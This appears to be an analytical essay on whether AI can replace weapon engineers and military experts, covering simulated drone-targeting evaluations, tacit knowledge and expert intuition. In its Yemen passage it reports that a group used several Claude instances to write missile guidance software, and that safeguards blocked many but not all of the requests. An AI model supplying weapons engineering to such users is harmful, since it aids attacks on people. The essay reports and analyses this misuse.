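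The other tasks followed a similar pattern. In one, the drone had to drop weights on a target, and a flight succeeded if its median miss was within five metres. Every model succeeded on at least 83% of flights against a stationary target. When the target moved, Opus 5 succeeded on 76% of flights and Kimi K3 on 53%. When the target weaved in gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28%, and no other model succeeded on more than 7%.

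In the remaining task, the drone had to fly a route while satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. With a good signal, every model except Sonnet 5 wrote software that typically stopped the drone within a metre or two of its destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5's software got the drone within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights, and Kimi K3's left it more than 100 metres away. All the models did poorly when the false positions drifted slowly away from the true ones.

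Anthropic warns that for engineering that must work reliably in battle, nothing substitutes for testing in hardware. The simulated images are far simpler than real ones, which makes some settings easier, although a vehicle is also easier to hide in them. Anthropic still calls the results a floor, because a real user would have the internet, existing code and other people to help. That is reasonable for what a person and a model could achieve together in the same simulator, but the code could perform worse in a real drone, which would meet conditions that the simulator leaves out.

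Anthropic gives no scores for human engineers on the flight tasks, so it is unclear whether Opus 5's 80% hit rate against the parked vehicle is better or worse than a person's. A good engineer with twelve launches might manage 95% or 50%. The task is realistic, since human engineers have already written software that steers some Ukrainian drones over the last few hundred metres. Anthropic does compare AI with people at working out where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of a geography game, who had a similar task with different pictures.

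### Reading test results

Once engineers have a physical model or a prototype, they test it and interpret the results. They test hypersonic engines, which work at more than five times the speed of sound, in wind tunnels and look for shock waves, thin layers where air pressure suddenly jumps. A test produces thousands of images per second. Researchers had to examine these by hand, pixel by pixel, according to Asia Times (2022).

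In March 2022 a team led by Le Jialing, of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, published a system that reads such images. Chen reported in *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* that the team considered the system significant progress towards AI that designs hypersonic weapons by itself. It found most of the shock waves without being told what to look for. It also built a store of knowledge that engineers could use to develop new engines.

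The team's comparison was narrower than the headline. According to EurAsian Times' *China's 'Mind-Boggling' Claims*, the system's markings were an 85% match to those of human experts, and its accuracy was nearly four times that of conventional software. Because the experts' markings were the standard, the comparison couldn't have shown the system to be better than the experts. The system took about nine seconds per image on an inexpensive, three-year-old graphics card. At that rate, a thousand images take two and a half hours, which is slow for a computer but much faster than a person working pixel by pixel.

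Finding a shock wave is one step in designing an engine. Engineers still have to build the model, choose the conditions in the tunnel and decide what to change when a shock wave forms in the wrong place. As with drone footage, faster searching could make this other work more valuable.

The system doesn't seem to have ended manual work in the field. *"Dongfang" Supercomputer Empowers Intelligent Design of Scramjet Engines* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Computer Network Information Center, still described traditional analysis of combustion in hypersonic engines as relying heavily on people to interpret the data. The centre was presenting newer work to speed this up. Combustion data differ from images of shock waves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

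### A failed rocket test in Yemen

Anthropic's report on misuse describes the clearest public case of people using AI to replace weapon engineers. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another missile in several versions, one of them hypersonic. Anthropic describes the group only by its location. Iran-backed Houthi rebels control that territory, according to Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026).

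The group used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to develop the software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and another to review the code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

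The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

The group clearly gave Claude work that programmers would otherwise have done, and in that sense used AI as a substitute for them. It is less clear whether Claude did this work to the required standard. Rockets can fail because of faults in the software, motor, airframe or launch equipment, and Anthropic could see only part of the programme. A single successful flight wouldn't have settled the matter either, since it is weak evidence that a weapon is reliable.

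People disagree about how scarce the skill was. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sees the case as an example of AI spreading expertise and expects more like it. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected that second-year university students could do comparable work as a group project. But a student project has a much lower standard to meet than a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres. If Robinson is right, Claude supplied a fairly common skill, but it could still have been valuable to the group, because a secret weapons programme can't easily advertise for programmers, and Claude let a few people run several pieces of work at once.

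Anthropic says the users in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware. In the Yemen missile case, someone had to know what the software should do, divide the work into parts and judge whether the answers made sense. Claude's usefulness depended on those skills, so it complemented the people who directed it while replacing others they might have hired.

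Claude also couldn't supply the materials. Houthi weapons assembly depends on imported components at every level, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. It reports that one operation in July 2025 seized 750 tons of Iranian military supplies, and that more than 80% of intercepted items were inputs for manufacturing. A group that loses such a shipment can't make up for it with better code, but working software may make the components that do arrive more useful.

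Finding out why a rocket failed also takes more than programming. Claude can look for errors in flight data and code, but someone has to recover the wreckage, inspect the parts and prepare another rocket. Experienced engineers may recognise a fault from earlier failures that nobody wrote down. Each new test uses up a rocket, whereas Anthropic's simulated drone could crash and fly again at almost no cost.

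A Russian team in the same report, probably made up of freelancers, used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that they flew a working swarm. In both cases, a few people produced software that might once have needed a larger team, and more of the remaining work was in building and testing hardware.

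States are better able than small groups to do that remaining work. Anthropic expects AI to give small groups expertise they lacked, and to help states that have too few engineers or analysts. A state with factories, test ranges and experienced designers can build and fly more of the designs the software produces, so it may gain more from the same AI than a militia does.

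## Can AI do without designers' unwritten knowledge, and can it invent?

Experienced designers are valuable to a weapons programme partly because much of what they know isn't recorded anywhere. Sceptics argue that AI can't learn this knowledge, because it learns from records such as texts, images and test data. They also argue that AI can only rearrange what people have already recorded, whereas war keeps creating a need for weapons that nobody has thought of. If both points are right, AI can make designers faster but can't make up for a shortage of good ones.

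### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." He called such knowledge tacit, and EBSCO's article on Polanyi says he used face recognition as an example. People can spot someone they love in a crowd almost instantly, but may not be able to explain how. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor argues that much of the history of computerisation could have been predicted from this gap. As long as programs followed written rules, programmers could not automate a skill that nobody could write rules for.

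The sociologist Harry Collins came to study tacit knowledge through his research on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. They needed contact with people who already knew how, and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* likens the process to learning a language. Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit simply because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what a colleague needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and cyclists draw on it to get through traffic, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book.

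Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do the same for collective knowledge. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Weapon designers make similar judgements about flawed parts.

### What weapon designers couldn't write down

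The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied these ideas to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that if nobody designed or built such weapons for, say, two generations, the skill might vanish. To recover it, people would have to reinvent much of it, even if every document survived.

Their main evidence was interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but these left out some of the physics. One interviewee reckoned they accounted for 95% of what happens at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers filled the gap with what they called judgement, meaning a feel for what would work and for which parts of a program to trust. One tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but failed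 because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, and took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the work. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how nuclear weapons spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain's team included people who had worked on the original, and took five years. These times are weak evidence about design skill because they also include producing the materials.

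The interviews have a weakness too, because many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But the few who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of judgement, and the laboratories' computer specialists didn't argue that programs were enough.

Soviet biological weapons provide a more direct test of whether written instructions are enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon and sent them to other sites for production. Each site received extensive protocols and samples, but neither could produce its weapon until the original scientists came to help. The anthrax plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, took five years to succeed. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge,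 but adapting the process to the plant took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment weren't enough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions from an AI are just another written protocol, and that a novice can't tell which of them are wrong. Some unwritten knowledge also belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. This suggests that no single expert could dictate it to a machine.

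In these cases, a lack of know-how delayed determined states by years, but every country eventually succeeded. According to an ISSF roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, the Soviet Union went on to produce "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiencies. AI could therefore matter a great deal without replacing every kind of know-how, if it cut five years of trial and error to two. The group in Yemen had a failed rocket test even with AI, but nobody knows how many failures it would have had without it.

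### Skills that machines learn from examples

Phones can now recognise faces, Polanyi's own example of unwritten knowledge. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, this became possible once the internet had made labelled pictures plentiful. Cars also now drive themselves through traffic. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had claimed computers could never drive cars, because driving rests on skills that nobody can turn into explicit instructions. Collins had argued that they would never drive in traffic, because that takes social knowledge.

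So a machine can learn a skill that nobody has written down. Lowney thinks neural networks succeed because they resemble tacit knowing. People combine many clues into a single meaning, as when they recognise a face, without attending to each clue. Similarly, a network combines many inputs into a single output in a way that its programmers can't readily trace. On this view, the machine has acquired tacit knowledge of its own without making the knowledge explicit.

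Trained networks weaken the argument about lost skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that people can't pass on tacit knowledge entirely through documents or computer files. That holds for human skills, but a trained network is a computer file, which an engineer can copy without understanding it. If a network did learn a retiring designer's feel for what works, the laboratory could keep that skill for as long as it kept the file and the means to run it.

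Whether a network can learn such a skill depends on its training data. In the late 1980s, factories sent one US laboratory 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system about parts with nicks and scratches, and designers decided whether the damage mattered. Ten years of reports on one system would contain roughly 20,000 decisions, enough for a network to learn something useful. But it would learn which parts designers accepted rather than which would have worked, because nobody could afford to test every scratched part.

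A network can also rely on the wrong clue. The essay in Communications of the ACM describes a commercial skin cancer detection system that was easily misled by surgeons' pen marks beside harmless moles. Similarly, software that learned from the designers might reject sound parts from one factory because the designers had rejected most parts from there.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that collective knowledge is still a barrier for AI because learning from the internet isn't the same as growing up among people, though he allows that future models might acquire an equivalent. A model could miss, for example, specialists' shared sense of what to take seriously. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss physicists who explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. A model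 that reads the journals will find that paper, but if nobody published a reply, it may find no sign that the experts dismissed it. A laboratory could narrow this gap by recording its meetings and design reviews, if its staff were willing to speak freely on the record.

### What sensors, robots and automated laboratories could supply

Much of a workshop's knowledge is missing from training data only because nobody has recorded it, and cameras and sensors can change that. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a manufacturing step in which workers judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean, and no instrument the factory tried was as good. A camera and a neural network might well manage it today, given enough footage labelled with the workers' verdicts. Touch is harder to record than sight, and a camera cannot capture what a mechanic feels when a bolt is about to strip.

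The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage. This is a rich source of training data for software that recognises vehicles, but it contains much less about what a technician did at the bench to make an unreliable drone fly.

Robots can also run experiments that nobody has run before. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 new computer-predicted compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, while software interpreted the X-ray measurements and chose what to try next. Chemists who re-examined the results argued in 2024 that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials, and that its error came partly from the software misreading the measurements. In this case the robots could do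 most of the handwork, but the system lacked an experienced chemist's ability to recognise doubtful data.

For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting experts' views on AI and weapons of mass destruction through interviews, a survey and a workshop. The experts thought AI was strong at digital design and weak at physical production and testing, where it could reduce but not remove the need for human expertise. Bajema and Zarka concede that robots, or models that master the basic laws of science, could change this. They also expect AI to create some new tacit knowledge, as teams learn by experience how to work with it.

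Robots can't do much about knowledge that comes only from rare, slow or destructive tests. They can inspect an old weapon more often than people can, for example, but they can't make it age faster. The United States carried out only 1,054 nuclear tests, whereas a missile's targeting software can learn from hundreds of thousands of images. Each nuclear test gave designers only an overall result, which several explanations might fit. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but they can also make people overconfident. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, some laboratory staff came to believe that their programs were "absolutely true", an interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi. A later test showed that the programs had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons.

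### Can AI produce anything new?

Sceptics also argue that a model can only recombine its training data. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* gives this idea some support by comparing large models to writing, print and internet search. Like these, the models give people access to information that others created, and they also reorganise and transform it. A sceptic would add that reorganising existing information does not produce new discoveries.

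Recent results in mathematics show that AI can invent. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It can't have copied these solutions from its training data, because nobody had found them before.

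The new proofs may often combine ideas that people already had, but so do most human inventions. In 2024 Russian forces began using attack drones that trail an optical fibre, so that Ukrainian forces can't jam the pilot's signals. Anti-tank missiles had trailed guidance wires since the 1950s, and hobbyists had been racing small drones for years. Putting the two together was still an invention, and it changed how both armies fought. A machine that could only recombine old ideas could therefore still invent important weapons.

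### Checking a proof and checking a weapon

Success in mathematics may not carry over to weapon design, because the two fields test ideas differently. When a proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step quickly, cheaply and with near certainty. An AI system can therefore generate thousands of ideas, keep the rare good one, and learn from the results of all the checks.

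The cost of finding a good proposal depends heavily on the cost of checking each one. If a proportion p of a system's proposals are good and each check costs c, finding a good one costs c/p on average. If one proposal in 10,000 is good, that average is $100 when each check costs one cent, and $1 billion when each check is a flight test costing $100,000.

The second figure falls to $1 million if one proposal in ten is good. That is why designers' judgement is so valuable where tests are expensive. A nuclear weapons designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that of every twenty things people proposed, perhaps one would reach a full test. To do without such designers, an AI must either make checking cheaper, for example with a trustworthy simulator, or become as good as they are at rejecting bad ideas before anyone builds them.

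Physical tests are also less conclusive than proofs. To be 95% confident that a missile works at least nine times out of ten, engineers need 29 successful tests in a row, because a missile that worked 90% of the time would pass all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If each missile costs $1 million, the missiles for these tests cost $29 million.

Some parts of a weapon are closer to mathematics, and engineers can try to prove that a chip or program meets its specification. MacKenzie's book shows how this can go wrong. In the 1980s researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER, which the press hailed as mathematically perfect. Computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas later sharply criticised the claim that anyone had proved its design correct.

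Even a flawless proof shows only that software meets its specification. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Investigators traced the failure to an error of 0.0001% in how the radar's software represented time. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, its timing was off by roughly a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. If the specification had required accuracy for only a few hours of running, the software could have been proved correct, and someone would still have had to realise that crews were now using the system in a new way.

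### Seeing that something new is needed

Solving a problem is a different skill from noticing a new one. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics after people had posed them and explained why they mattered. Those results are strong evidence that AI can find new solutions, but they don't show that it can recognise which new weapon an army needs, a skill close to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgement.

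The war in Ukraine has required both skills. Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers turned racing drones into weapons that a pilot steers by video. Russian forces jammed the radio links, so Ukrainian makers changed frequencies, and the Russians adjusted their jammers. After Russia introduced drones guided by optical fibre, Ukraine built its own. Other makers added software that completes the attack if the pilot loses contact. Soldiers hung nets over roads to catch drones. Much of this took weeks or months, whereas the largest US weapon programmes take over a decade.

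In many of these cases the need was obvious. A pilot whose screen keeps going blank can easily tell that something is wrong, but finding the cause is harder because jamming, a bad aerial and a low battery can look alike. An AI with flight records from hundreds of crews might diagnose jamming sooner than any single pilot, by detecting that drones on one frequency fail near the same village. This would work only if crews recorded their failures, and a crew under fire may simply launch another drone without doing so.

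Invention sometimes depends on redefining the problem. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of long-range Shahed drones, which cost far less than most of the missiles that can shoot them down. Ukrainian firms saw that the main problem was the cost of each shot, and built small, fast interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. An engineer trying to improve air defence might instead have designed a more accurate missile. An AI that tracked spending and missile stocks could have identified the cost problem too, but only if people had let it question the requirement rather than just asking it for a better missile.

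There is little direct evidence on whether AI does this well. The closest is the experiment in which an agent listed the changes it would have made to an engineering part if it had had more freedom, but people had still set the goal. A better test would give a model the same reports that a Ukrainian workshop received in a given month and compare what each decided to build next. The model would have to know nothing about what happened afterwards, or it could just remember the answer.

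Cheap drones make weapon design more like mathematics because proposed changes can be tested quickly. A small attack drone costs around $500, so 29 test flights use up less than $15,000 of drones even if every one is destroyed, and crews at the front fly many more than that every day. An AI that proposes changes to such drones could therefore make up for a shortage of designers much sooner than it could in ballistic missiles. But unlike a mathematical proof, a successful drone test can go out of date. A drone that gets through in March may fail in May because the enemy has changed its jammers, and pilots are usually the first to find out, when they lose one.

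## When can expert intuition be trusted, and can machines match it?

Weapon designers can test many of their hunches before anyone depends on them, but commanders often can't. In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz estimated that three-quarters of what a commander must consider is obscured by uncertainty. He used the French term coup d'oeil, or "glance", for the ability to grasp a situation quickly despite this. The term originally meant judging space and time by eye, especially when cavalry had to move fast, but Clausewitz widened it to "the rapid discovery of a truth" that most people would miss or reach only after long thought. He paired it with resolution, the courage to act on that insight and take responsibility for it.

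Psychologists have learned a good deal about how experts make quick judgements and when they get them wrong. Their findings can help us assess whether a machine might have coup d'oeil, which we couldn't do if it were a mysterious gift.

### How fire commanders decide

Much of this knowledge comes from firefighters. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, reports interviews about difficult incidents with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted in more than one way. At more than 80% of these points, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and knew at once what to do. They compared options at fewer than 12%, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices.

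Klein and colleagues named this process recognition-primed decision. It works roughly as follows:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises the situation as typical of a kind.
2. Recognition brings to mind a goal, a typical action and some expectations about what will happen next.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular place.
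4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander takes it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or turns to the next most typical action.
5. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.

The process gives a commander a workable idea quickly, but it may not be the best one. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He imagined using the standard harness, then a standard strap, and rejected each because turning her over to fit it would be dangerous. He then thought of the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which buckle from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was too big for the woman, and she slipped out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. A simple rope would have been better, but the commander never thought of it.

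Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real source was in the basement. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they usually do, though he credited a sixth sense. Software with the right sensors could in principle detect the same mismatch, if engineers had recorded enough ordinary fires for it to learn from.

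The study is better evidence of how commanders make decisions than of whether those decisions are good. Klein and colleagues relied on memories of unusual incidents, sometimes had to suggest the alternative options themselves, and didn't try to measure whether the decisions were right. Their data also suggest that recognition is less useful in unfamiliar situations. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was beyond the local firefighters' experience. The officers there deliberated between options at 8 of 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents. They also had more time, which may explain part of the difference.

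### When a formula does better

Other psychologists who have studied experts were unimpressed by their judgement. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at college and whether a person would become violent. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had.

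A much larger review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the fixed procedures did better in 63 of the studies and people did better in 8, with no difference in the other 65. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. So formulas usually did at least as well as experts, but their advantage was often small.

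The main reason seems to be that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. He then worked out how much weight each clinician tended to give each score, and turned these weights into a formula. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

Suppose a clinician's usual weighting of the scores correlates at 0.5 with the truth, where 1 would be perfect. The clinician is sometimes tired or distracted, so the actual judgements correlate at 0.8 with that weighting. If the lapses are random, the judgements correlate with the truth at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the formula, which always applies the same weighting, stays at 0.5. A formula misses anything useful that the clinician notices outside the scores, but in Goldberg's study this reduced accuracy less than the lapses did.

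As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and interviews, and felt sure he could tell who would do well in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain of them.

In many of these studies, people gathered the information that went into the formula, such as ratings from an interview, so the studies don't show that formulas can work without people. People seem to be better at noticing things than at combining them into a forecast.

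### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote together, because Kahneman had spent his career studying the failures of intuition and Klein its successes. They mostly agreed, and concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, because wrong intuitions can feel just as convincing as right ones.

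A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves in both reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. Feedback can also mislead. They describe an early 20th-century doctor who kept predicting correctly which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them himself, by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

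A pilot's work meets both conditions most of the time. The laws of aerodynamics don't change, and a pilot finds out about a bad landing immediately. A review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, listed test pilots among the professionals who show real expertise. Enemy pilots are less predictable than aerodynamics, but practice fights can give feedback within minutes.

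Expert performance is more mixed in intelligence work. Shanteau found that photo interpreters performed well but intelligence analysts performed poorly. An interpreter who identifies a vehicle in a photograph may be able to check the answer against a clearer picture the next day, while an analyst who predicts whether a government will go to war may wait years for the outcome and may never learn whether the reasoning was sound. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein warn that analysts who are good at short-term questions can become overconfident about long-term ones.

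For a battalion commander, who leads several hundred soldiers, lack of practice is usually the bigger problem. Much of the work is regular enough to learn, such as estimating how long a tired company will take to cross a river. But the fire commanders in Klein's study had been to hundreds of house fires, whereas an officer in peacetime may take over a battalion without ever having fought in a battle. Exercises help, though they can reward bad habits, such as parking vehicles in the open because the other side has no drones. A long war gives commanders plenty of feedback, but the intuitions they form can become dangerous when the enemy changes its methods.

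A head of state in a nuclear crisis meets neither condition. There have been few such crises, each different from the last. Leaders can rehearse in exercises, but nobody can check how realistic these are, because no leader has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power. In an article for CSIS, the strategy scholar James Johnson argues that strategy needs human "genius" and intuition because AI predictions tend to get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war. Sparse data is a reason to distrust a machine's prediction in a nuclear crisis, but it doesn't make a president's gut feeling trustworthy, because people lack experience of such events too. Careful reasoning and advice from others would be a better guide, if there is time for them.

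### Where intuition is easiest to replace

The conditions that make intuition reliable also suit machine learning. Kahneman and Klein write that a good algorithm needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The similar cases correspond to an expert's practice, and the measured outcomes to the feedback an expert learns from. Intuition is therefore most trustworthy where a machine can most easily learn to replace it, so a pilot's intuition is easier to replace than a president's.

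The overlap isn't complete, because people can practise without anyone keeping records. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could often detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they used. Some weren't in medical textbooks, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A program trained only on the hospital's existing records might have missed these cues. But once researchers had identified the cues, they could teach them to new nurses, and a hospital could start recording them.

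People also need fewer examples than machines do to learn some skills. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. This gives people an advantage in work that follows regular patterns but has few recorded examples, which probably includes a good deal of ground combat.

Algorithms have an advantage over people where cues are weak because they use those cues more consistently, although they are still often wrong. They also have an advantage where everything is highly predictable, because they avoid the occasional lapses of attention that cause people to fail.

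### Two recent comparisons with experts

Meehl's formulas used a handful of numbers, so they couldn't show whether machines would match experts at perceiving things. Working out where someone took a photograph is a better test. It suits both intuition and machine learning, because road signs, plants and buildings are stable cues and each photograph has a correct location.

In its test, Anthropic asked AI models to work out where 6,000 outdoor photographs from the website Flickr, spread across the continents, were taken, without search tools or location data. Mythos Preview, its best model, had a median error of 37 kilometres. Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street-level images. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 kilometres in 458 matches. Players in a much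 lower division had a median error of 1,714 kilometres.

These numbers aren't directly comparable. The players could look around and move through the scene, whereas the models were given one still picture. But people often upload photographs of well-known places, which may be easier to identify than ordinary roads. The lead also depended on the model. Mythos 5's median error was 47 kilometres, but Opus 5's was 181, slightly worse than that of players in the second-best division. Anthropic got similar results with photographs taken after the models' training data ended, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the models' performance.

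An analyst could use such a model to narrow a search but not to aim a weapon, because Mythos Preview placed only 24% of the photographs within a kilometre. Some errors resembled human ones. Two models recognised the name of a pub in Cape Town, fixed on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand, and guessed Wellington and Melbourne. Anthropic adds that its tests don't reproduce the task of finding someone quickly on a thinly populated battlefield.

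Medical diagnosis is closer to a commander's work in that a doctor has to decide what to find out next. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in Science in October 2026, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system, in which several AI agents propose and debate diagnoses, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

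In an earlier, less fair version of the comparison, Microsoft reported in 2025 that its system scored 85% and physicians 19.9%. As The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out, the physicians could not use textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The later study removed part of this objection by allowing reference materials, and the AI still won easily.

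The remaining objection is that the study left out the specialists or whole teams who usually handle cases this hard, as 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. Generalists rarely see such diseases, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions they had little chance to develop good intuitions about them. The result for more typical emergency cases is therefore more informative. Doctors often see cases of this kind, yet the physicians were right 47% of the time and the AI 80%.

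Both sets of cases were simulations. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, notes that most comparisons between AI and doctors use written cases, which don't show whether an AI is safe or effective with real patients. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and described the symptoms. War adds difficulties that medicine lacks, since an enemy may plant false evidence and the correct assessment may never be confirmed.

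### Does expertise need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that computers could drive, also argued more generally against machine expertise. He thought that beginners follow rules, while experts simply see what matters. Because what matters depends on the situation, a programmer who tries to write it down needs rules for when each rule applies, then rules for applying those, without end. In his view, people avoid this problem because they have bodies that move, need things and can get hurt, and because they are already involved in a situation when they start to think about it. A computer, he argued, has only a list of facts and no basis for treating some as more important than others.

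With funding from the US Air Force, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a model of how people progress from novice to expert. In one of their examples, flight instructors taught trainees to scan the cockpit instruments in a fixed order. Researchers tracked the instructors' eyes and found that they didn't follow that order themselves.

The eye-tracking result is good evidence that experts don't use the rules they teach, but neural networks don't need those rules either. Dreyfus recognised this, and by the 1990s he was arguing instead that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. Otherwise it might learn a pattern that fits every training example but makes no sense to a person, as image recognition software sometimes does.

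Critics replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, but she had learned a great deal about the world from books people read to her and could talk about it fluently. Harry Collins took this to show that language can supply much of what Dreyfus thought came from the body. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, with feelings and a sense of inside and outside. Language models are a stronger case because they have no body, yet Mythos Preview can often tell roughly which part of the world a street is in.

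Physical experience may still matter where text and images leave out something an expert can feel. One officer in Klein's study ordered his crew off a factory roof because it felt spongy, a sensation that firefighters learn to recognise only by walking on sound and weak roofs. A robot could measure how far a roof gives under its weight, but someone would first have to send robots onto many burning buildings to collect the data.

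Personal danger may also improve judgement. Kahneman and Klein suggest that the experts Klein studied were less prone to overconfidence partly because their mistakes could hurt them. Machines don't face this danger, but developers can penalise them during training for being confident and wrong, which might have a similar effect. This would work best on tasks with many known outcomes, unlike judging nuclear warnings.

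### Petrov's decision

The best-known defence of human intuition in war is the story of Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, but his superiors depended on his assessment, and they would have had only minutes to respond. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

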